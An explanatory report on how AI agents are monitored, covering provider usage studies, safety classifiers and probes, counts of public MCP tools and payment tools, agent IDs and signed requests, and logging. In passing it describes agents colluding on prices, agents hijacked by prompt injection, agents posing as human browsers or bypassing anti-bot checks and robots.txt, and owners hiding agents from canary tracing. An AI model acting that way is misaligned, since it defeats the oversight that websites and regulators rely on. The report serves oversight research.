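A random sample of these 300 calls would make coding look dominant, although only one agent in 21 does any coding. Anthropic acknowledges this bias and says its sample reflects the volume of agents' activity rather than the number of agents or uses.

The same bias affects the safety figures. If the coding agent in the example asked for approval before every call and the email agents never asked, 67% of calls would have a human involved, but 20 of the 21 agents would run without one. Anthropic's 73% is therefore consistent with most agents having human supervision or with most having none. A regulator who wants to know how many businesses let agents write to customers unsupervised needs a count of agents or businesses, which this sample cannot provide.

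OpenAI's data show how large the difference can be. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text that models write. Among engineers at client organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but for the average engineer the share was only 26.8%. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. A few heavy users account for most of the difference, and many of their colleagues had not used Codex at all.

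### What a provider cannot see

The most serious gap in the API data is that Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from the same agent's session. A request usually includes the conversation so far, so Claude can often see what led up to it, but the sample does not show what the agent did next. Anthropic therefore cannot use the sample to measure how long customers' agents run, how many there are, or how often they fail.

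Anthropic also cannot tell whether an action had any effect in the world. When an agent orders a trade, the request looks the same whether the trading system is real or simulated. The company believes many of the apparent data thefts in its riskiest groups were security tests but could not confirm this.

Privacy protections create other gaps. The method drops groups below the minimum size, so it is likely to miss a new or unusual agent until many customers use something similar. Anthropic also says it never analyses the behaviour of a specific individual or customer for this kind of research. A regulator with a question about one company's agent would need a different method, with different legal safeguards.

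Each provider sees only the use of its own models. If an agent sends some requests to Claude and others to GPT, neither provider has the full record. No provider receives any data from an open-weight model running on private hardware. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) warns that published usage studies cover mainly American platforms, with little evidence from Chinese ones. This gap matters more as Chinese open-weight models spread.

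### Newer studies from providers

Anthropic published another study of Claude Code in June. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt set off around ten actions, but prompts from people who knew the subject well set off 12, compared with 5 for novices.

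These figures measure delegation better than turn length does, because they show what people hand over as well as how long the agent works. But the researchers looked only at interactive sessions and left out non-interactive use, which they describe as a substantial share of activity. An agent is least likely to have anyone watching it during non-interactive use.

Johnston and colleagues used automated labelling in a similar way at OpenAI. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. A model also estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request in a small sample from individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take such a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December to 25.6% in May. About two-thirds of outside users never ran two agents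 at once in the week studied, while almost 29% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at some point.

The study examined work rather than risk, so it measured output, running time and the reuse of instructions. These measures don't show what permissions the agents had or whether anything went wrong. The study also found that the line between chatbots and agents is blurred, since 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool, compared with 60.3% of Codex turns. Any provider's count of agents therefore depends heavily on where it draws that line.

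Perplexity has studied its own agents too. Johnston and colleagues summarise one study of its browser agent, whose early users gave it tasks ranging from shopping to learning. A second study compared matched tasks on its search product and its more autonomous Computer product, and found that Computer did more of the work and finished it sooner.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Main omission |
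|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 (API) | Single tool calls | Links between calls |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (Claude Code) | Turns and sessions | Agents built by other companies |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude Code sessions | Non-interactive use |
| Johnston and colleagues, June 2026 | Users, requests and tokens | Agents built by other companies |

Only the first of these studies covers agents that other companies have built on a provider's models, even though the ability to monitor such agents made provider monitoring attractive.

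### Outside researchers and the limits of privacy

Providers choose what to study and what to publish. In August, Anthropic announced a pilot that partly addresses this. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, and each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and material that might help people misuse Claude.

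However, the pilot did not cover most agents, because Anthropic left out all data from API customers and business accounts. METR's study of Claude Code is the only one of the three specifically about an agent, and its topic is productivity. Anthropic also found the process slow and expensive, partly because its staff reviewed every group description before release.

Anthropic commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London, whose testers had two weeks to try to identify users from the released data. They failed, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to prevent this by rewriting its descriptions and substantially raising the minimum number of users per group. But people monitoring agents want information such as the name of a widely used harness,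 so stronger privacy will make the data less useful to them.

Some researchers think the privacy protections are still too weak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system that held artificial medical chats. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they could plant conversations that made the published summaries reveal the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. They argue that combining several informal protections does not guarantee privacy, and note that at least one rival system offers mathematical guarantees.

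Anthropic considered attacks of this kind and judged them possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know the dates of the sample in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand, and that the audit did not consider this. They also found that fewer chats are vulnerable when the sample is larger. The danger to any one user is therefore probably small at present, but it would grow if providers let many more outsiders help design studies, as independent monitoring would require.

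### Checking traffic as it happens

Usage studies describe what agents did weeks or months ago. Providers can also use classifiers, models trained to recognise particular kinds of content, to check requests and replies in real time, and can block a reply before it reaches the agent.

The main objection used to be the extra computing that monitoring requires. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and caused Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for the new version at about 1%.

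Most of the reduction in compute comes from checking in two stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first tried a small model that read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Because it read everything, the small model still used about 77% of the system's compute. They then replaced it with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute, and only the exchanges it marks as suspicious go on to a more compute-intensive check. The finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Google has worked on the same idea, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several experiments that used probes as a low-compute first screen.

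The 1% figure does not apply to monitoring agents in general. Anthropic's classifiers screen for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is recognisable from the text. Whether an agent should have deleted a file depends on what its user wanted and what the file was for. A classifier for such mistakes would need more context and would probably make more errors.

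Flagged cases can also create work for people. If 0.05% of exchanges were flagged, a service that handled a million a day would produce 500 flags daily. An automatic block may be enough for weapons content, but other cases need a person's judgement. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. If the system flags a rejection, a reviewer has to decide whether it was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill in handling alerts.

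Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies match monitoring to the stakes, paying close attention to an agent that checks loan applications and little to one that summarises meetings. They also want a common format for records of which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it read, because this information is now split among companies. A bank can follow the first recommendation on its own because it knows what each of its agents is for, whereas a model provider would have to infer this from the prompts.

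## The case for measuring agents from public traces

A central bank that wants to know whether agents have begun to make payments has no access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's traffic, and the companies building such agents may have published nothing about them. But it can look at the tools available to agents, because many developers publish their MCP servers on GitHub with a description of each tool. Public package libraries also record how often people download these servers. Anyone can collect this information without permission from a model provider, an agent developer or a deployer.

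Public tools can also appear well before large companies offer the same features. In *How are AI agents used?*, the fullest study of this kind, Merlin Stein of the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford gives the example of calendar tools. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024, ten days after the release of MCP. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its Claude app in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. An unofficial server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared in January 2025, three months before the official one.

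Stein picked these examples with hindsight, so they do not show how often an early tool later becomes common. Measuring that would require taking every tool from a given month and counting how many later appeared in major products, which Stein does not report doing. A sudden rise in one kind of tool therefore justifies a closer look but not a forecast.

### How Stein counted and labelled the tools

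Stein searched GitHub for projects that had at least one star and mentioned "mcp server" in their name, tags or description, then added servers from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and from two well-known lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, had a model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) discard anything that was not an MCP server, and kept only servers whose public description clearly set out their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, an average of about nine each.

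Counts of Model Context Protocol projects vary widely with the rules for what to include. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes one earlier dataset of 2,297 verified projects and another of about 14,000 servers and clients. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) list 78,302 candidate servers but have yet to measure how many are genuine. Growth under fixed counting rules is more informative than any single total, which means little by itself.

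Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted each tool by its direct impact, using the tool's name, description and inputs. A perception tool gathers information, for example by searching Ticketmaster. A reasoning tool analyses something, and an action tool changes something outside the agent, for example by sending cryptocurrency or editing a file. The model also labelled each server as narrow-purpose if it connects to one service or database, or general-purpose if it gives the agent an open environment such as the web or a whole computer.

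To estimate the stakes, Stein used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. Its 18,796 tasks are too many for one prompt, so the model first chose one of 12 broad categories for each tool, then one of about 33 groups in that category, then one of about 47 tasks in that group. Each chosen task was linked to an occupation, which O*NET scores from 0 to 100 using workers' survey answers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Stein counted occupations above 75 as high-stakes and those from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes.

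This measure is crude because each tool is given the score of an occupation. A tool that processes medical images and one that authorises prescriptions could both receive a doctor's score. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations mostly support the less consequential tasks in those occupations, so the scores probably exaggerate the stakes of many individual tools. The choice of occupation also depends on the last and most specific step of the sorting, which Stein considers less reliable than the first.

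Finally, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, to monthly download figures from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. The figures are per server, so Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. Each download of a browser server with 20 action tools and 5 perception tools adds 20 uses of action tools to the total, even if the agent only reads web pages. Each download of a search server with one tool adds a single use of a perception tool. Popular servers with many action tools therefore strongly influence the results.

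### How far to trust the labels

To check the model's labels, fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled a sample of 100 servers or tools without seeing the model's answers.

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impact (perception, reasoning or action) | 81% | 0.7 |
| Field of work, per tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Field of work, per server | 78% | 0.32 |
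| Ability to make payments | 83% | 0.42 |
| Generality (narrow or general) | 72% | 0.3 |

The percentages can flatter a method, because labellers will often agree by luck when one label is very common. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The model labelled 51% of tools as perception, 13% as reasoning and 36% as action. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 40% of the time, so 81% agreement is a good result. The generality label is much weaker. About a fifth of servers are general-purpose, so random labels in that proportion would agree about two-thirds of the time, not far below the observed 72%.

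Stein describes the kappas as agreement among the human validators, whereas the percentages compare the humans with the model. The field of work can therefore have a higher percentage for servers than for tools but a lower kappa. If trained people cannot agree on which servers are general-purpose, as the low kappa for generality suggests, the category is probably too vague, and a better model would not fix that.

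Mistakes about a few servers could also distort the download figures. Thirteen servers account for 79% of the npm downloads, and 13 account for 43% of the PyPI downloads. Checking these by hand would be fairly quick and would improve the accuracy of the download trends more than labelling another thousand obscure tools.

### What changed in sixteen months

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tools for particular programs drove the early growth, and tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server, drove most of the later growth. The rise was steeper for servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Action tools make up 36% of published tools, so people download the average action tool far more often than the average tool of other kinds.

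The direction of this change is credible because the label behind it is fairly reliable and the change is large, but its exact size is less certain. The baseline is the month MCP came out, when there were few servers and downloads. Stein also read each server's description only once, in October 2025 or February 2026. A server that could at first only read files and later became able to edit them would count as having action tools from the start, which would make the measured rise too small. The assumption that each download uses every tool may have made it too large. "Action" covers everything from saving a text file to making a bank transfer, so a rising share does not by itself mean that agents are doing more dangerous things.

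General-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period, a smaller change that depends on the least reliable label. Stein also reports that 94% of general-purpose downloads were of servers that let agents act. If this is roughly right, agents make many of their changes on the open web or on somebody's computer, where the range of possible actions is widest.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. Programmers are the most likely to install packages from npm and PyPI, so downloads probably overstate their share of agent use. Stein checked this against use counts from Smithery, which include remotely hosted servers. Software's share there is 80% in the study's text, but 65% or 75% in an appendix table, depending on the measure.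 All of these figures give software a clear majority, though a smaller one than in the download data.

The study also looked for signs that coding agents had helped write the servers. Some agents add their name to each change they make, and others leave configuration files behind. The share of new servers with such evidence from their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Claude accounted for 69% of the servers with AI help. Many servers written with help from a chatbot leave no such sign. When Stein ran a commercial AI-text detector on the descriptions of 197 projects, it flagged 85, only 24 of which the main method had caught. The 62% figure is therefore probably an underestimate, although a person can write the code and have a chatbot write only the description. Some of the increase may come from programmers switching to coding agents that add their name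 to changes.

This trend could eventually undermine the method. An agent that can write a reliable tool whenever it needs one does not need to download a public one, and its developer has no reason to publish the tools it writes. Stein accepts that monitoring public tools would then stop being useful.

### The trial on payment tools

Stein developed the monitor partly through a collaboration with the Bank of England and tested it on payments. Financial authorities have reason to care about payment tools because large numbers of agents could move money quickly, and cryptocurrency transfers are hard to reverse.

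The model ranked each server from 0 to 4 by how far it would let an agent go in making a payment:

- 0: no payment functions
- 1: can only view information, such as invoices or past payments
- 2: can create a payment request or link, but cannot complete the payment
- 3: can pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal
- 4: can pay directly, for example by signing a cryptocurrency transfer

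The number of servers able to carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein found a trend towards tools for direct cryptocurrency payments. The institute's web summary of *How are AI agents used?* gives figures of 46 and over 1,200, but its count stops in January 2026.

Payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the total number of public MCP tools grew about 36-fold, from 4,888 to 177,436. Comparing servers with tools is only a rough check, but it provides no evidence that developers were turning to payments faster than to other uses. The absolute number may still matter to a regulator, because a thousand ways for an agent to send money are worth knowing about even if they are a small share of what agents can do.

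Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank was working with the AI Security Institute on risks from AI agents. The letter was a reply to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. She also wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that threatened the whole system, and that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and markets. In June, she said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. She did not attribute either position to the tool counts, so it is unclear whether the trial affected any decision.

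Tool counts would be most useful for deciding whom to question. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority survey firms about AI only every two years, whereas a computer can repeat Stein's count every month. But the count does not show which firms use a payment tool or how much they send. Stein recommends using public tools for early scanning, followed by interviews, surveys and usage data. Data used for scanning need only justify asking a bank some questions, a much lower standard than proving a risk.

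### A download is not a use

A download shows that a computer fetched a package, but not that an agent ever called the tools in it. Someone may download a server once and use it daily for a year. A company that tests its software on a thousand temporary machines a day may download the same server a thousand times without using it for any real task. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, and relies more on changes in share over time than on totals.

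Some downloads come from bots rather than users. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a study of what makes people download software, explains that many of the known bots in PyPI's logs copy packages to other servers for faster access or security. The study excluded downloads by known bots. Stein doesn't describe such a filter, but bots would distort the shares only if they favoured some kinds of tool over others.

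Configuration files give more direct evidence of use than downloads do. Developers who want their agents to use a particular server list it in a file that the agent software reads when it starts. Tounoussi and colleagues found 9,200 of these entries in public projects and matched 5,975 of them to a known server. An entry shows that somebody chose to connect the server, whereas a download may be only an experiment. The researchers caution, however, that an entry does not show that the server was actually used. The files are also public only when the project is, so a bank's internal agent would not appear.

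Published tools may not work, either. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried once to start each of 400 servers drawn at random from those in the official MCP registry that users install from npm. Only 195 responded properly; 150 failed to start, and 53 needed a password or key. Some might have worked on a second attempt, and Stein's requirement of at least one star probably excludes some abandoned projects. Still, the number of published tools must be well above the number that an agent could use today.

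MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Researchers could use these marks to learn directly much of what Stein used a model to infer, but Afsar found that 59% of the tools on the working servers had no such marks.

### The tools that leave no download

Private tools are the most obvious omission. A company that connects an agent to its own payment system has no reason to publish the connection, and such tools may well carry the highest stakes. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

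Remotely hosted tools are becoming a larger problem. Their makers run them on their own machines, and agents connect over the internet without downloading a package. Afsar counted every server in the official registry twice in the summer of 2026:

| | 14 July | 22 August |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in the registry | 16,548 | 24,135 |
| Installed locally only | 50.4% | 43.6% |
| Hosted remotely only | 42.6% | 49.7% |

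By August, anyone who relied on downloads would have missed about half the registry, though, as Afsar says, two counts cannot establish a trend. The registry had also become more important. Stein left it out because it was about a tenth the size of Smithery in February, but six months later it held more servers than Stein's whole sample.

Researchers can look for remote servers by contacting them directly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) did this because its researchers did not trust registry entries to reflect the security of running servers. Such scans have to be frequent because servers can disappear quickly. In an audit cited by Afsar, 42% of the confirmed internet-facing servers had disappeared within three days. A scan also finds only servers that accept connections from strangers, and it cannot count their users.

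General-purpose tools raise a different difficulty, because researchers can see the tool without knowing what agents use it for. An agent with a browser can pay through an ordinary checkout form, and the payment monitor would miss it because the browser tool's description doesn't mention payments. As people rely more on general-purpose tools, counts of specialised tools reveal less about any particular industry. Stein suggests tracking published skills (written instructions for particular jobs) instead. A skill for filing tax returns would reveal the purpose even if the agent does the work in a browser. Nobody has yet shown that this would work at the scale of the tool study.

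### Where the downloads come from

The geographical results are the weakest part of the study. Only 528 of the 11,174 servers with action tools, about 5%, had download data by country. All of that data came from PyPI, and none of it was later than October 2025.

Stein also gives conflicting figures for China's share, about 5% in the text and 11% in a table that compares the study with others. According to a note, the table covers all types of tool, while the map behind the text covers only action tools. This could explain the gap, but the introduction describes the 5% as a share of all tool usage. The American share also varies, from about 50% in most places to 57% in the conclusion.

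China's real share could be higher than either figure, because PyPI mainly serves Western programmers and its records omit installations from local copies of the library. The records also show where the machine is, not where the user is, so an agent that a French company runs on a rented American server would count as American. The data support the claim that a large share of PyPI downloads come from the United States, but they are a poor basis for ranking countries by their use of agents.

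### Scoring whole agents from public signals

Stein's study measures tools, and the same server may be part of thousands of different agents. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, use public traces to compare the agents themselves. They score 50 agents on 18 signals, which they collect automatically at intervals from five minutes to a day. The signals feed into four factors:

| Factor | Weight | Main signals |
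|---|---|---|
| Benchmark performance | 35% | Published scores on five tests |
| Adoption | 25% | GitHub stars, package downloads, installs in the code editor VS Code |
| Community sentiment | 20% | Tone of posts on sites such as Reddit, Bluesky and Hacker News |
| Ecosystem health | 20% | Number of contributors, recent updates, share of reported problems closed |

The researchers chose these weights by judgement. To test whether the scores reflect anything real, they ranked the 35 agents with public code using only the benchmark and sentiment factors, then compared that ranking with measures not used to produce it. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.52 with GitHub stars and 0.49 with the number of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Agents that perform well and attract favourable comments therefore tend to get more attention from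 programmers. This is reasonable evidence that the signals are connected, but stars and questions are only indirect signs of use.

Codex and Devin, another coding agent, both score zero for adoption because Gao and colleagues treat them as closed products with no public code, package or editor extension to count. But OpenAI's data show that Codex had a large and fast-growing user base in 2026. The zero means only that the researchers could not see any adoption from outside, and they call it a "measurement boundary" that does not reflect quality.

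But the zero still counts toward the total as if it had been measured. Codex scores 0.464 overall, below the open-source agent OpenHands at 0.530. With Claude Code's adoption score (0.368), Codex would total 0.556 and overtake OpenHands. For the same reason, Devin falls from third on a coding benchmark to ninth in the combined ranking of the same 11 agents. Across those agents, the combined score barely correlated with the benchmark (0.03), but leaving out adoption raised the correlation to 0.57. The researchers admit that part of the apparent difference between their ranking and the benchmark comes from what they could not observe.

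The scoring also handles missing data inconsistently. An agent with no published benchmark gets a neutral 0.5 for performance, while an agent with no visible adoption gets no points for adoption. A company therefore loses points for keeping its user numbers private but can gain them by withholding a poor test result. The underlying list also wrongly attributes OpenClaw to Anthropic instead of Peter Steinberger, and the paper names Cursor both among the agents with a VS Code marketplace listing and among those without one.

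Gao and colleagues advise reading the scores of closed products alongside benchmark rankings. It would be clearer to leave these products' adoption scores blank or mark them "None found", as the AI Agent Index does.

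## The case for identifying agents and logging what they do

A central bank can use a count of payment tools to see that agents may be sending money. But a bank that receives a suspicious transfer needs to know whether an agent sent it, which agent, and on whose behalf. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has worked with several groups of co-authors on ways to answer these questions. Under their approach, agents would carry identifiers that others could check, and the companies involved would keep records of what the agents did. They compare this to licence plates, which let the authorities find a car's driver through a registry.

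### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures. It focuses on agents that a company runs for its users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, because the company already sees all the agents' inputs and outputs.

| Measure | Who would operate it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The company running the agent attaches it; websites, tool makers and other parties read it | Shows that an agent is involved, and possibly which one |
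| Real-time monitoring | The company running the agent, and tool makers | A chance to stop an action before it does harm |
| Activity log | The company running the agent, and tool makers, each for the part they see | A record for working out afterwards what happened |

Real-time monitoring does not require anyone to store the agent's activity, which matters to business customers who want their data kept confidential. But it can catch only problems that are recognisable at the time, such as a payment above a set limit. Some problems are visible only when several agents are examined together. If a group of shopping agents colluded to raise prices, each agent's behaviour might look normal, and a monitor would need identifiers to see which agents had dealt with one another.

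*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate ID for each instance of an agent, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two sessions with the same product can behave differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one. Each ID would consist of a unique string and information about the agent, or links to that information, such as its system card, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents it created or that created it.

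Their example of a scam shows how an investigator could use these links. A user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents, which may run on different companies' systems. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs from the call records to the companies that ran the sub-agents, with a warrant if necessary. The links lead back to the original agent, and the company running it can look up the user's account.

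Chan and colleagues concede that the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the callers' IP addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time. A user could also break the chain by copying text from one session into another by hand. Even an intact chain leads only to an account, which may be in a false name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025) therefore add identity binding, in which someone verifies a legal identity and links it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for good reason, much as internet providers share customer information in criminal investigations.

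An agent can be traced without carrying a permanent ID. *Who Owns This Agent* (2026) proposes planting a canary, a distinctive piece of text, where a misbehaving agent will read it. The vendor that serves the agent then searches its traffic for the canary and finds the account. Detection was nearly perfect when the owner was not trying to hide. For owners who were, the paper used canaries that depend on meaning rather than exact wording, so filtering them out also damaged the agent's work. The method reveals less about ordinary users than permanent IDs would, but it requires someone to notice the agent while it is still active and a vendor to take part.

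### How a website checks a signed request

An identifier is of little use if anyone can copy it. Browsers and other programs send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that can give, for example, the name and version of Chrome, but any program can send any string. A digital signature is much harder to fake. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), also known as RFC 9421, sets out the general method for signing web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) adapts it to agents and other bots in a draft standard for a scheme called Web Bot Auth.

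Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, recorded a real example by asking ChatGPT Agent to visit a test page. The request and the check work as follows:

1. The agent's software selects the parts of the request to sign. In Willison's example these were the website's domain, the type of request, the path of the page, and a line giving chatgpt.com as the signer's address.
2. It adds the time, an expiry time one hour later, the name of the key, and a random value that it will use only once. It then signs all of this with a private key, which OpenAI keeps secret.
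3. It sends the request together with the signature and a list of what the signature covers.
4. The website downloads OpenAI's public keys from a fixed address on chatgpt.com, or uses a saved copy, and picks the key that the request names.
5. The website reconstructs the signed text from the request it received, and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. The test fails if a signed part has changed or if the signer used a different private key.
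6. The website checks that the signature has not expired. It can also check that it has not seen the random value before, which stops someone from copying a valid request and sending it again.

A successful check proves that someone with OpenAI's private key signed those parts of the request, so the request came from OpenAI's systems unless someone stole the key. In this example, the signature did not cover search terms or other details at the end of the page's address, so a program relaying the request could have changed them without causing the check to fail.

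The signature also does not identify the user. Meunier and Major forbid keys that belong to a particular person, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has excluded end-user authentication from its working group's scope, according to *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. In the licence-plate comparison, the signature identifies the car-hire company but not the driver. An investigator would still need OpenAI's records to find the user. The signature also does not show that the user approved the action or that the agent is working properly, since an agent controlled by a prompt injection would sign its requests as usual.

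### What agents disclosed at the end of 2025

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index that signed its requests. Staufer and colleagues found that seven had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, which websites could use to recognise them. Six used user-agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.

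A Chrome-like user-agent string is weak evidence of concealment, though it matters more when the agent offers no other identification. ChatGPT Agent's signed request to Willison carried the string for Chrome on a Mac, although another line in the same request gave the operating system as Linux. Willison at first thought this looked dishonest, then found the signature. Meunier and Major offer an innocent explanation for such strings: an agent may use Chrome's underlying software and send the string so that websites display properly.

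An older way for websites to instruct bots is robots.txt, a public file that lists the pages they should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, and the file was designed for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines and similar services. Six developers in the Index state that their crawlers obey it. Agents that act for a user often do not, and Perplexity defends this by arguing that its assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches a page for someone. But Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, had also documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic labels to get around blocks. Browser Use, another developer in the Index, advertises that its agent can bypass anti-bot systems. Sixteen agents had no clear public policy on robots.txt, on tests designed to exclude bots, or on how they access websites.

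### Adoption since then

Websites can now check signatures more easily. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI signs requests from a later product, the Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, and four companies that host or protect websites (Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel) verify the signatures automatically. A site can also verify them itself, but engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek list several small mistakes that make the check fail, such as assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order.

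Progress on a common standard has been slower. The IETF's working group had planned to submit its signing standard for approval in April 2026, but the draft was still on the agenda for its 22 July meeting (IETF, 2026). A June draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a registry and a descriptive card for agents that sign. Private directories already do part of this. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's operator and the address of its public keys, and notes that end users can control what the agent does.

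### Amazon and Perplexity

OpenAI has a commercial reason to identify its agents, since it wants websites to let them reach sign-in and checkout pages. Perplexity had the opposite incentive with Comet, because Amazon had told it before the release that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

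Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred Comet's agent from password-protected parts of Amazon. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as reported in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

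The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. In the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with help from Perplexity's tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had accessed the site illegally. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

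According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first federal appeals court ruling on how the computer-fraud law applies to agents. But it concerned only the temporary order and did not end the lawsuit. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the court limited its decision to the facts before it and set no broader principles for agents.

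The decision is still a setback for Chan's programme, which relies on websites to encourage identification by refusing or restricting agents without IDs. Amazon may try to detect and block Comet by technical means, but the threat of a computer-fraud claim is now weaker, at least for agents that work through the user's own browser. The dispute also suggests that developers will identify their agents if websites then let them in, but will resist if websites use the identification to block them.

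### What to log, and how much

Agents are easier to supervise than employees in one respect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design them to produce detailed records of what they do automatically. But different companies hold different parts of the record. When Perplexity's Comet buys something on Amazon, Amazon has the order, while the screenshots and instructions pass through Perplexity's servers.

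Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common log format, which would make such records easier to combine. They want its design to specify from the start what companies log, who can read the logs and how long companies keep them. Anyone combining two companies' logs would also need to know which entries belong to the same agent, and Chan's instance IDs would make that possible.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging everything is impractical. For their bank with agents that check new clients, a full log would contain every call to a model, every reasoning step, every tool call and every exchange with another agent. They don't put a price on this, but an invented case gives a sense of scale. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to check a client, and each step adds 8 kilobytes of text. Because the harness resends the accumulated text at every step, a log of complete requests would store the first step's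 text 50 times:

| What the bank stores | Per client | For 10,000 clients a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every request in full | About 10 megabytes | About 100 gigabytes |
| Only the new text at each step | 0.4 megabytes | 4 gigabytes |

A large bank could afford to store either amount. Screenshots would take up much more space, but the bank would probably spend more on searching the logs, protecting the clients' data in them and having people review the results than on storage. A sensible format can therefore save considerable space, but people would still have to review what the searches find.

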